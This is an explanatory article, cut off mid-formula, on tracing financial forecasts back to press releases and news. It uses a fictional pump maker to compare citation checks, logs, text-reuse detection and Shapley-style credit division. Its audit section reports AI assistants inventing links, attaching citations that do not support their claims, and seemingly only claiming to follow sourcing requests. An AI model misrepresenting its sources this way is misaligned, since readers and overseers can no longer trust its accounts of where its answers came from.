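# Tracing a model's predictions back to news and press releases: methods, evidence and limits

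## What it means to trace a prediction to a news item

Banks, funds and data companies use models to forecast share prices, company results and other events. Many of these models take in text such as news articles, company announcements and regulatory filings. People who rely on a forecast often want to know which text produced it, because they may have to defend a trade or find out why the forecast went wrong. The answer is called an attribution, which is a claim, often with a score, that a particular input contributed to a particular output.

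Tracing a prediction to a news item can mean two things. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that two research fields use the same word for separate techniques. One field looks for documents that support what a model wrote, and the other looks for data that made the model write it. A document can do either without doing the other.

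### An invented case

Ostrey is a fictional company that makes industrial pumps and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange. On Tuesday a brokerage analyst publishes a note arguing that Ostrey's orders have picked up and that its shares are too cheap. On Wednesday at 16:05, just after the market closes, Ostrey issues a press release raising its guidance, which is its forecast of its own results. At 16:07 a news wire publishes a rewritten version of the release. That evening a model predicts that the shares will rise on Thursday.

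A press release is the company's own account, and the company chooses what to stress. Journalists at a news agency such as Reuters write the wire story and send it to subscribers, many of them traders. A filing is a document that the company must submit to a regulator. In the United States, filings are annual and quarterly reports (Forms 10-K and 10-Q) and, for significant events in between, Form 8-K. Companies must usually file Form 8-K within four business days of the event, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) note that press releases resemble news stories in content and style, while filings are long and contain many tables.

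The times in the example are realistic. Under NYSE's *Timely Alert Procedures*, a company may not publish material news after the close until 16:05 or until the official closing price of its shares is out, whichever comes first. But two minutes is slow for a wire. In WAN-IFRA's *From lab to newsroom* (2025), Chris Peters of Reuters gave a target of 30 seconds from the arrival of a press release to the key alerts. To help meet it, Reuters uses Fact Genie, an AI tool that scans the document in under five seconds and suggests headlines. By July 2026 some Reuters alerts went out in six to eight seconds, according to a Nieman Lab article that Roush (2026) quotes on the trade site Talking Biz News. In a March post on the same site, Roush (2026) reports that Alessandra Galloni, the editor in chief of Reuters, said much of the agency's news for financial audiences is press releases and similar announcements.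 Ostrey's release and the 16:07 story should therefore count as one piece of evidence, because they are the same announcement in two wordings, and software may have produced part of the second.

### From document to forecast

The release passes through several pieces of software before it can affect the forecast, and each can drop the text, change it or alter its weight. *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) describes one such path in enough detail to follow Ostrey through it, although the system did not beat simple baselines.

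The program first looks up Ostrey's ticker, the short code for its shares, and asks a news service for recent articles, going back at least a week. The results include the analyst's note only if the service carries it. The program then assigns each article to a trading day, moving anything published after 16:00 New York time to the next trading day. The release and the wire story therefore count as Thursday's news.

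Next, the program removes duplicates by headline. If the wire kept Ostrey's headline, the program keeps the earlier item, deletes the wire story and records that two outlets ran the news. If the wire wrote a new headline, the program may keep both items and count the same announcement twice. It also drops articles that never mention Ostrey or its ticker, and a language model removes sentences that look irrelevant to the company, such as legal disclaimers.

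A second language model gives each remaining article separate scores for "bullish", "bearish" and "neutral". The program combines these scores across articles, using this weight for each one:

weight = √(recency × horizon) × log₂(1 + number of outlets) × h

Recency shrinks with every trading day, so Tuesday's note scores lower on it than Wednesday's release. Horizon measures how well the forecast period matches when the market usually reacts to that kind of event. The last factor, h, is 0.5 for headline-only items and 1 otherwise. The program outputs "positive" if the combined bullish score is at least 0.56 and no lower than the bearish score.

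Under this formula, a story can raise the weight of a press release even if the story's text never reaches the sentiment model. If the program deletes the wire story as a duplicate, the outlet count still rises from one to two and the logarithm from 1 to about 1.58, which increases the press release's weight by more than half.

Other systems convert each article into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a forecasting model on the vectors. Still others put the articles in a large language model's prompt and ask for a forecast. The text a language model receives when it makes a prediction is its *context*. This approach provides no table of article weights to consult, because any influence a press release has runs through the model's whole computation.

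### Three routes

A release can affect a prediction as an input on the day, but text can also affect one because it was in the model's training data. *Parametric memory* is what a model can reproduce from its trained weights without being given a document. For example, Wu and colleagues report that news from outside Bloomberg made up 5.31% of the training text for BloombergGPT, a language model that Bloomberg built in 2023, while filings made up 2.04% and press releases 1.21%. The financial documents ran from March 2007 to July 2022. A model that finished training before Wednesday can't have Wednesday's release in its weights, but it may well have years of Ostrey's earlier releases, together with reports of what the shares did afterwards (a source of look-ahead bias when researchers test a model on past dates).

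The remaining route from a release to a prediction is through a summary written by another model. LSEG's *News Briefs* feed offers short summaries of company announcements, written by generative AI. According to LSEG's *PUBT News Briefs Fact Sheet*, the summaries draw on company websites, press-release wires and regulatory filings, and each carries a link to the original or an identifier for it. Suppose Ostrey's release contained a cautious sentence about European orders and the summary left it out. A forecasting model that receives only the summary still depends on the release, but without the caution. A record of the model's inputs would list the summary, so anyone tracing the prediction back to the release has to know what the summary was based on, which the link or identifier shows.

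A sentiment score is a more extreme case. It reduces the release to a single number for how bullish it is, and no later step can distinguish that release from any other with the same number.

These routes can operate together. The model may receive the wire story in its prompt, along with a sentiment score for the press release, and process both using weights trained partly on earlier Ostrey news. Whether the press release mattered is then a separate question for each route, and an experiment on the prompt tests only what is in the prompt.

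### Support and cause

Worledge and colleagues define the two senses of attribution precisely. Let *z* be the piece of output that needs a source and *s* a candidate document. The score for *corroborative attribution* is one if *s* supports *z* and zero if it does not. Support can mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, where *z* follows logically from *s*. This definition does not involve the model, so if a different model had produced the same sentence about Ostrey, the same documents would corroborate it.

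*Contributive attribution* concerns whether *s* helped cause the output, which depends on the model. The score, between zero and one, is based on a comparison with the same model trained without *s* or, if *s* is in the prompt, with the same prompt without *s*. Worledge and colleagues treat the prompt case in an appendix. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses that case by scoring individual sentences by how much their removal changes the probability of the response.

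A change in the model's answer can be defined by the model's numerical fit to the original answer or by the answer's meaning. Worledge and colleagues use the example of the moon's diameter, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. If the model without the document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the meaning. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not, even though the wording and its probability may have changed a great deal. Similarly, removing the Ostrey release might make the model slightly less confident while the forecast remains "rise". Whether the release contributed then depends on which definition the user had in mind.

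Forecasts also fit the corroborative definition poorly. Ostrey's release contains no statement that the shares will rise on Thursday, so by a strict test it supports only a premise of the forecast, that Ostrey raised its guidance. The analyst's argument that the shares are too cheap comes closer to supporting the forecast itself, although the note is weaker evidence of what happened on Wednesday. People who cite a press release as support for a price forecast have usually supplied the step from premise to forecast themselves.

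A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A corroborative method may find no source for the false statement, because nothing in the context supports it, while a contributive method finds the sentence that the model misread. For example, if the model wrote that Ostrey had raised its dividend, it might have misread the sentence about guidance.

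Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require a cited document both to support the statement and to have causally affected it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved page that agrees. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from parametric memory and attached the page afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation. Checking the page against the answer cannot distinguish the two cases, because the answer is the same in both. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, add that a page that agrees with a claim but did not produce it has no confirmatory power.

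### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation of a forecast can be convincing without showing how the model made it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction.

Suppose the Ostrey forecast comes with the explanation that the shares should rise because the company raised its guidance after the close. An engineer deletes the press release from the prompt and runs the model again, and the forecast stays the same. This proves little, because the wire story repeats the news, so she deletes both. The forecast still stays the same. When she restores them and deletes the analyst's note, the forecast turns neutral. In this run the forecast depended on a broker's opinion from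 the day before, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. A fund that believes the explanation will think its model responds to company announcements, and may trust it on a day when there is an announcement and no note.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a more serious setting, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

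A passage can also be good evidence for a prediction and have almost no effect on it. Suppose Ostrey's release includes a paragraph recalling that the company has usually met its raised forecasts. An analyst would count that in favour of a rise. But the model's training text contained the same history, and the model's prediction is the same with or without the paragraph. An attribution method that scores the paragraph near zero has therefore measured the paragraph's effect correctly, even if the user concludes that the method is broken.

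Whether such a score is faithful is disputed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish the contribution of a text from the contribution of the knowledge in it. The Ostrey paragraph contributed nothing as text, although the knowledge it carried may have mattered a lot. They want a method to give supporting passages high scores in either case, and by that standard the near-zero score is a failure. They also compared how four well-known methods ranked passages before and after a model had learned some of the material in training, and found that each method's two rankings agreed only moderately. For Llama 3 8B, an open language model, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a measure where identical rankings score 1. A user can't tell from a low score alone whether the passage is irrelevant or the model's weights already hold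 its content.

Experts asked which explanation looks right can judge only its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be faithful on every input, and they ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

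### Three questions

Someone who points to Ostrey's press release as the source of the forecast could be answering any of these:

1. Does the document agree with the output?
2. Did the document change the output?
3. Did the event in the document move the price?

A careful reader can settle the first by comparing the two texts. Settling the second requires access to the model, or at least the ability to run it again with different inputs. The third does not involve the model. It concerns an event in the world, the raised guidance, which the release, the wire story and any later filing all report. Settling it requires share prices and an estimate of how they would have moved without the announcement.

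A news item can match the explanation for a prediction without having affected the prediction. In the engineer's experiment, the press release agreed with the explanation in every detail but made no difference to the forecast.

A yes to the second question, whether the model used the news, does not imply a yes to the third, whether the news moved the shares. Suppose that in a different run, deleting the release and the wire story does turn the forecast neutral, and the shares rise on Thursday as predicted. The model used the news and the forecast was correct, but something else may have caused the rise. Every pump maker may have risen that morning after a large customer of the industry announced new spending, or investors may have bought on Tuesday after the analyst's note, so that the guidance was already in the price by the time Ostrey published it. The news can also move the shares without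 the model using it. The shares can jump because of the new guidance on an evening when the news feed failed and the model predicted a rise from the analyst's note alone.

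## Logs, text matches and citations

The engineer can find out whether the news feed failed on Wednesday evening by checking the system's records, without running the model again. Records, text comparisons and citation checks are usually the easiest evidence to get about a prediction's sources, because they use material that already exists. They can sometimes rule out a document almost completely, but they are much weaker evidence that a document affected the prediction.

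### What a log proves

A *retrieval log* records what a system fetched and when. A useful one includes the search query behind each prediction, the articles returned, the time each article arrived and the exact text that went into the prompt. If the log shows Ostrey's release in the prompt at 18:00 and a forecast at 18:01, the release was available to the model, but the log can't show that the model used it. In the engineer's deletion experiment, the release was also in the prompt, and removing it did not change the forecast.

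A log is stronger evidence that a document did not affect a forecast than that it did. If the release first reached the system at 18:05, it cannot have affected a forecast made at 18:01. But the engineer has to check every route into the system, because a summary or a sentiment score for the release may have arrived earlier through another feed.

Logs also tend to contain many more documents than the answer cites. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Press Gazette, 2026) reports a study of local news questions by Searchable, a company that sells advice on visibility in AI search. Searchable found that ChatGPT's searches returned pages from 12.3 websites on average and that the reply used four. These figures don't measure whether the remaining pages changed what ChatGPT wrote.

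Timestamps cause trouble because a single item can have several. Ostrey issued its release at 16:05, a data vendor may have received it some seconds later, and the forecasting system may have stored it minutes after that. Only the storage time shows whether the model could have read it before making a forecast. If a news site republishes the wire story at 18:30 and the engineer finds only that copy in the archive, a forecast from 18:00 will seem to come before the news, although the model had the original.

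Edited articles produce the opposite error. The wire story's page may still show 16:07 after an editor adds a paragraph at 19:00 about how the shares moved in evening trading. A researcher who later tests the model on that page will give it information that did not exist at the time of the forecast, which is look-ahead bias. The system has to save the text itself, because a link leads to whatever the page contains today. It can also save a hash, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if any character changes, so an auditor can later confirm that a stored copy is the version the model received.

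Newspapers and websites also republish agency stories, a practice called syndication. A log may therefore list a regional newspaper as the source of a story that a news agency wrote from Ostrey's press release. The entry is accurate about where the system got the text, but the newspaper did no reporting of its own.

### Finding the first source behind many copies

*Text-reuse detection* finds such copies by comparing their wording. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts the runs that two documents share. Suppose Ostrey's release has 400 words and the wire story 150. If no run repeats within a document, they contain 396 and 146 runs, and suppose 90 of these appear in both. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of similarity, divides the shared runs by all the distinct runs:

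90 / (396 + 146 − 90) ≈ 0.20

This looks low because the short story leaves out most of the long release. Dividing by the number of runs in the story instead gives 90 / 146 ≈ 0.62, so much of the story repeats the release. The second measure suits news better, since a wire alert is often much shorter than the document behind it.

Comparing every pair of articles in a large archive would take too long. Programs therefore compute a short numerical signature for each article, designed so that similar articles get similar signatures. They then compare in full only the pairs whose signatures are close.

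This produces a group of related articles but does not show who copied whom. The item with the earliest reliable timestamp is the obvious candidate for the original, although the original may be missing from the archive. Additions to the text help trace the copying. Suppose the wire reporter added a sentence comparing Ostrey's new guidance with analysts' forecasts. A newspaper article that repeats this sentence almost certainly derives from the wire story, even if it links to Ostrey's own website. An article that has the release's wording without the extra sentence probably came straight from the release, unless an editor cut the sentence.

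Text matching misses thorough rewrites, which share few runs of words with their source. It can also link otherwise unrelated articles because they quote the same remark by Ostrey's chief executive. An engineer who finds the original learns how the text travelled between publishers, but not what the model did with it.

### Matches in the training data

Researchers can make a similar comparison between a model's output and its training data if they have the data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. The data for one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The tool takes only about 4.5 seconds per answer because its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow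 it, so the tool can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

The search has five steps:

1. Find every run of words in the answer that appears verbatim in the training data and is not part of a longer matching run. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most unusual runs. The program multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens and keeps the runs with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
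3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each run. If there are more than ten, the program picks ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole answer, using a standard search score called BM25.

In tests on 98 conversations, the language model GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked document on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82. So the tool usually finds something on the topic, though often not a close match.

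Liu and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. But they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

The warning applies especially to financial news. Suppose an OLMo model explains its Ostrey forecast by writing that the company "raised its full-year guidance on strong demand". Thousands of press releases from other companies may contain that phrase, and the tool will show ten of them. The model would very probably have written the same words if any one of the ten had been missing from the training data. The text that led the model to expect share prices to rise after such announcements could be an article on investing that shares no phrase with the answer. Estimating such influence requires retraining the model or using an approximation to retraining, such as influence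 functions.

Exact matching also works poorly when the source's wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code in which some names had changed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each changed name split a long match into short pieces that appeared in many documents. A journalist who changes a few words in each sentence of a press release would presumably cause the same problem.

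If a forecast is only the word "rise" or a probability, the tool has almost nothing to search for. The engineer can run the tool on the explanation that comes with the forecast, but Wednesday's release is too recent to be in the training data.

### Checking whether a citation supports a sentence

Citations point to documents the model could read at the time, which makes them more useful for Wednesday's news. Software can guarantee that a cited quotation is genuine. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude splits retrieved documents into chunks with identifiers, and that its Citations feature copies the quoted chunks into the answer word for word. The Pleias-RAG models write out quotations themselves, so the system can't fully guarantee that they match the source. Even an exact quotation may not support the sentence it follows.

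A common standard for support is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues set out in 2023. A sentence meets it if it is true based solely on the sources given. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, an automatic test in line with this standard. ALCE checks support with an *entailment model*, which takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 if it does not.

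Suppose a model writes, "Ostrey raised its guidance, and a broker thinks the shares are too cheap", and cites the press release, the wire story and the analyst's note. ALCE joins the three passages, and the entailment model checks whether the sentence follows from them. It does, so the sentence scores 1 for *citation recall*. A sentence scores 0 if it has no citations or if its citations together don't fully support it.

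ALCE then tests each citation separately to calculate *citation precision*. A citation counts as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it. The analyst's note passes, because nothing else covers the second half of the sentence. The press release and the wire story both fail, because neither mentions the broker and either one is enough to cover the guidance. Precision is therefore one in three, although all three citations are accurate. If the model had cited only the release and the note, its precision would have been perfect.

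Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks citations that support only part of a sentence. *ALiiCE* (2024) addresses this by breaking each sentence into single claims and checking the citations for each one, which would give credit to both the release and the wire story. It also points out that several long passages joined together can exceed an entailment model's input limit. This is a concern with company filings.

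The judge also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE matched human annotators 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that some researchers have proposed large language models as judges instead of entailment models, but that human evaluation remains the gold standard for subtle cases.

An experiment with ALCE shows that a passage can support an answer without having influenced it. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions with no documents in its prompt, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These passages could not have influenced the answers because they were added afterwards, yet citation recall was still 26.7%. It was 73.6% when the prompt included five passages.

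Developers can also raise citation recall without changing how the model processes text. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while the correctness of the answers stayed about the same.

These tests also apply only to the factual sentences around a forecast, since no press release entails the forecast itself.

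### Audits of deployed assistants

Two large audits in 2025 tested citations in products that the public was using. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the first, which is described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in total. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. To keep the task easy, the researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

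eWeek's *Musk's Grok 3 '94% Inaccurate'* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the AI tools' responses were wrong or misleading. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. TechSpot reports that the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got slightly more answers right than the free ones but also had much higher error rates, because they more often gave confident wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Some tools invented links or cited syndicated copies instead of the original article. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

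This audit resembles text-reuse detection more than ordinary use, because the tool starts with a passage and has to find its source. A high score would show that a tool can identify an article, but not which articles shape its answers when someone asks about the news.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) tested that more ordinary situation in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 of the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

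Gemini accounted for much of this:

| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited a named broadcaster with phrases such as "according to" but linked to another source or to none. The study's design may have encouraged this, because every question began by asking for the broadcaster's own material where possible. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have only claimed to follow that request. The raters also worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, so their employers had an interest in the result. But many of the reported failures were simple ones that a rater could confirm by checking whether a link led to a page containing the claim.

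The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. It referred to only three of them in the text, and one of the others was a 2012 article about mumps.

Deutsche Welle, the German international broadcaster, found a case closer to the Ostrey problem when it asked Gemini what Nvidia is famous for. Half of the sources in the answer came from Nvidia. One sentence praised the company's graphics cards, but the source cited for it did not support the claim. Deutsche Welle thought much of the language came from Nvidia's marketing. If that is right, promotional text shaped the sentence, but the citation pointed to a different source. The similarity in style is only a clue, since Gemini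 could have learned that style from other companies' websites.

Results may have improved since. Between the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the assistants have changed again since mid-2025. The follow-ups are smaller or less well documented, but they don't suggest that the problem has gone away. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication from January 2026 found results close to those in other countries. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's news throughout one September. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026), he received 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article. Only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*,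 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on ten weeks of daily questions to leading chatbots. The chatbots answered many of the 22 questions reliably, but were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

The startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in a study it announced in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports the company's claim that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it holds, readers who check only the answers with weak-looking citations will miss those most likely to contain hidden errors.

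These audits measure whether an assistant names the right article or whether the article supports the claim. None tested whether removing an article changed the answer, so they provide no estimate of how often a cited article caused the answer.

### Counting citations and paying for them

Several companies publish tables of the news outlets that AI assistants cite most. The tables disagree partly because the companies count different things and use different data, as Digiday's *AI surfacing is messy* explains. Buzzstream counts links to a publisher's website, using 4 million citations from 3,600 prompts. Similarweb counts mentions of a publisher's name, with or without a link, using data from the browsing of real users. Similarweb's top three were Reuters, The Guardian and AP, while Profound's list included NerdWallet, Bankrate and Tom's Guide. Reuters was the only outlet to appear in all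 three companies' tables.

Estimates of journalism's overall share of citations also vary. Buzzstream found that news publications supplied 14% of citations. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* reports that Muck Rack, which sells a database to public relations firms, put journalism at about a quarter of 15 million citations. The two companies used different prompts and different assistants, so both figures could be right. Both figures also come from companies that sell services to people who want more visibility, and Similarweb declined to give Digiday its raw data.

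This matters mainly because some companies have begun to pay publishers by citation count. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, launched a chatbot in 2026 that shares half its revenue with publishers. Stelter reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* that each publisher's payment depends on how often the chatbot cites its journalism. The rule is simple and publishers can check it, but a publisher earns as much from a post-rationalised citation as from an article that supplied the whole answer, and nothing from an article that shaped the answer but wasn't cited.

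Other schemes try to base payment directly on contribution. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes a move from "pay per crawl", where an AI company pays each time its software collects a page, to "pay per use", where it pays only when the page contributes to an answer. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, made this change in July 2026. Supporters cite research by AirOps, another vendor, which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. Pachal objects that the other 85% can still affect the answer's content. He points to a study by Ahrefs, also a vendor, which found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on topics but rarely credits it.

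Suppose a chatbot reads Ostrey's press release, the wire story and a newspaper's copy of the wire story, and cites only the newspaper. If payment follows citations, the newspaper receives all of it and the agency that wrote the story gets nothing. Text-reuse detection could be used to redirect the money to the agency. But if the chatbot would have given the same answer from the free press release alone, it is hard to say what either publisher contributed, and counting links won't resolve this.

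Companies that sell web content to AI developers charge for delivery, whether or not the model uses the page. Exa, for example, charges $1 per 1,000 pages of full text. A log is therefore enough to verify the bill.

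## How a prediction is divided among articles and words

Anyone who wants to pay publishers according to contribution, or to know how much of a fund's Ostrey forecast came from the press release, needs a rule for dividing credit for one output among several documents. Several such rules exist, and they can give the same document very different shares of the same forecast.

### Models that add up their articles

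The division is easiest when the model itself is a sum. Suppose a program gives article *i* a sentiment score sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results:

forecast = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Article *i*'s share is wᵢsᵢ. The shares add up to the forecast by construction, and computing them doesn't require running the model again.

Even an exact share can differ from the effect of removing the article. Many programs compute the forecast as a weighted average of the articles' scores. Suppose two articles have equal weight and bullish scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The forecast is 0.7, and the shares are 0.45 and 0.25. Removing the weaker article raises the forecast to 0.9, so including it lowered the forecast by 0.2 even though its share was positive.

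A large language model has no such weights, but an engineer can run it on chosen sets of documents and compare the outputs. Let v(S) denote the output when the model receives only the documents in the set S.

### Leaving one document out

For example, an Ostrey model that does respond to company news might score how bullish it is from a press release P, a wire story W that rewrites P, and an analyst's note A. The score is 0 with no documents and 0.6 with either P or W alone. P and W together still give 0.6, because W only repeats P. Adding A always raises the score by 0.2, so all three documents give 0.8.

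*Leave-one-out* scores a document by the drop in output when the engineer removes it and keeps everything else:

LOOᵢ = v(all documents) − v(all documents except i)

This takes one run for each document plus one for the full set. P and W each score 0, because when one is removed the other still carries the news. A scores 0.2. The three scores add up to only 0.2 of the 0.8, and the analyst's note appears to be the only document that mattered.

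*One Fact, Many Places* (2026), an audit of tests that use long documents in which the same fact appears more than once, describes this as a known weakness of removal-based methods. The two zeros are correct in a narrow sense, since the forecast would still have been 0.8 without the press release. But they don't show that the guidance news had no effect.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The engineer imagines adding the documents one at a time, records how much each raises the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

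φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(documents before i, plus i) − v(documents before i)]

Three documents have six orders:

| Order of arrival | P | W | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, W, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| P, A, W | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, P, W | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| W, P, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| W, A, P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A, W, P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Whichever of P and W arrives first gets the whole 0.6, and each arrives first in half of the orders. The shares now add up to 0.8.

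In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several existing methods into one framework, which they named SHAP. These methods explain a model's output by giving each input a number and adding the numbers up. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among such methods, only the Shapley value has three desirable properties. The numbers, together with a starting value, sum to the output. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, that input's number does not fall.

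That uniqueness holds for a given v, and choosing v means deciding what the model receives in place of a missing document. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this choice is often the most consequential one in a Shapley calculation.

The other difficulty is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the documents, which takes 8 runs for three documents and 1,048,576 for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents and finds the exact computation feasible only for small numbers of them. Engineers usually approximate the answer by randomly sampling some of the orders in which the documents can be added.

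### Copies, and documents that matter only together

If the engineer treats P and W as one story, the story gets 0.6, the sum of their separate Shapley values of 0.3 each, and the note gets 0.2. Grouping still affects the ranking. If nine outlets rewrite the release, ten documents carry the same news, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.06 when scored separately. The analyst's note then ranks first with 0.2, although the guidance news contributed three times as much. Leave-one-out gives all ten documents zero. It therefore makes sense to find the copies first, with text-reuse detection, and then divide the forecast among stories.

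Copies also matter if sources are paid according to their scores. If the news wire publishes a second version of its story, P and the two wire versions get 0.2 each. The wire's total rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although it has added no information.

*MaxShapley* (2025) presents a method for sharing credit among overlapping sources in AI search. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. For any set of sources, only the best support score for a point counts. Suppose the press release supports a point with a score of 1 and the wire story with 0.8. Averaging what each source adds to the best score over the two possible orders gives the release 0.6 and the wire story 0.4. Although this uses the arithmetic of a contributive method, it is corroborative attribution, because the scores measure whether a source supports the finished answer.

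Conversely, leave-one-out assigns too much credit when documents matter only in combination. Suppose article C reports that a government has approved a large water project, and filing D states that Ostrey will supply all the pumps if the project goes ahead. The score stays at 0 with either document alone but rises to 0.5 with both. Removing either one from the pair lowers the score by 0.5, so leave-one-out assigns a total credit of 1.0 for an effect of 0.5. Shapley gives 0.5 to whichever document is added second and averages over both orders, so each document gets 0.25.

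| Score | P | W | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document on its own | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All of these numbers are correct, because each row measures something different. The top row shows how much a document would change the forecast if there were no other news, and the leave-one-out row shows how much the forecast would change if only that document were removed. The Shapley row divides the total among the documents, giving every order of arrival equal weight. An engineer who wants to know whether it was safe to drop a news feed needs the leave-one-out row. Someone splitting a fixed sum of money needs shares that add up to the total, as the Shapley values do.

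The equal split between C and D is a convention. C and D produce the 0.5 together, and Shapley's formula divides any such joint effect equally among the documents that produce it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticizes equal splitting for ignoring how the output changes along the path from one input to the other, and uses that path to divide the joint effect instead. For two documents, reporting the joint effect undivided is often clearer.

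### LIME's local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the area around a single input. For text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
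4. Fit a weighted sum of word presences to the outputs, using at most K words, where the user chooses K.

The fit looks for the simple model *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,  with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

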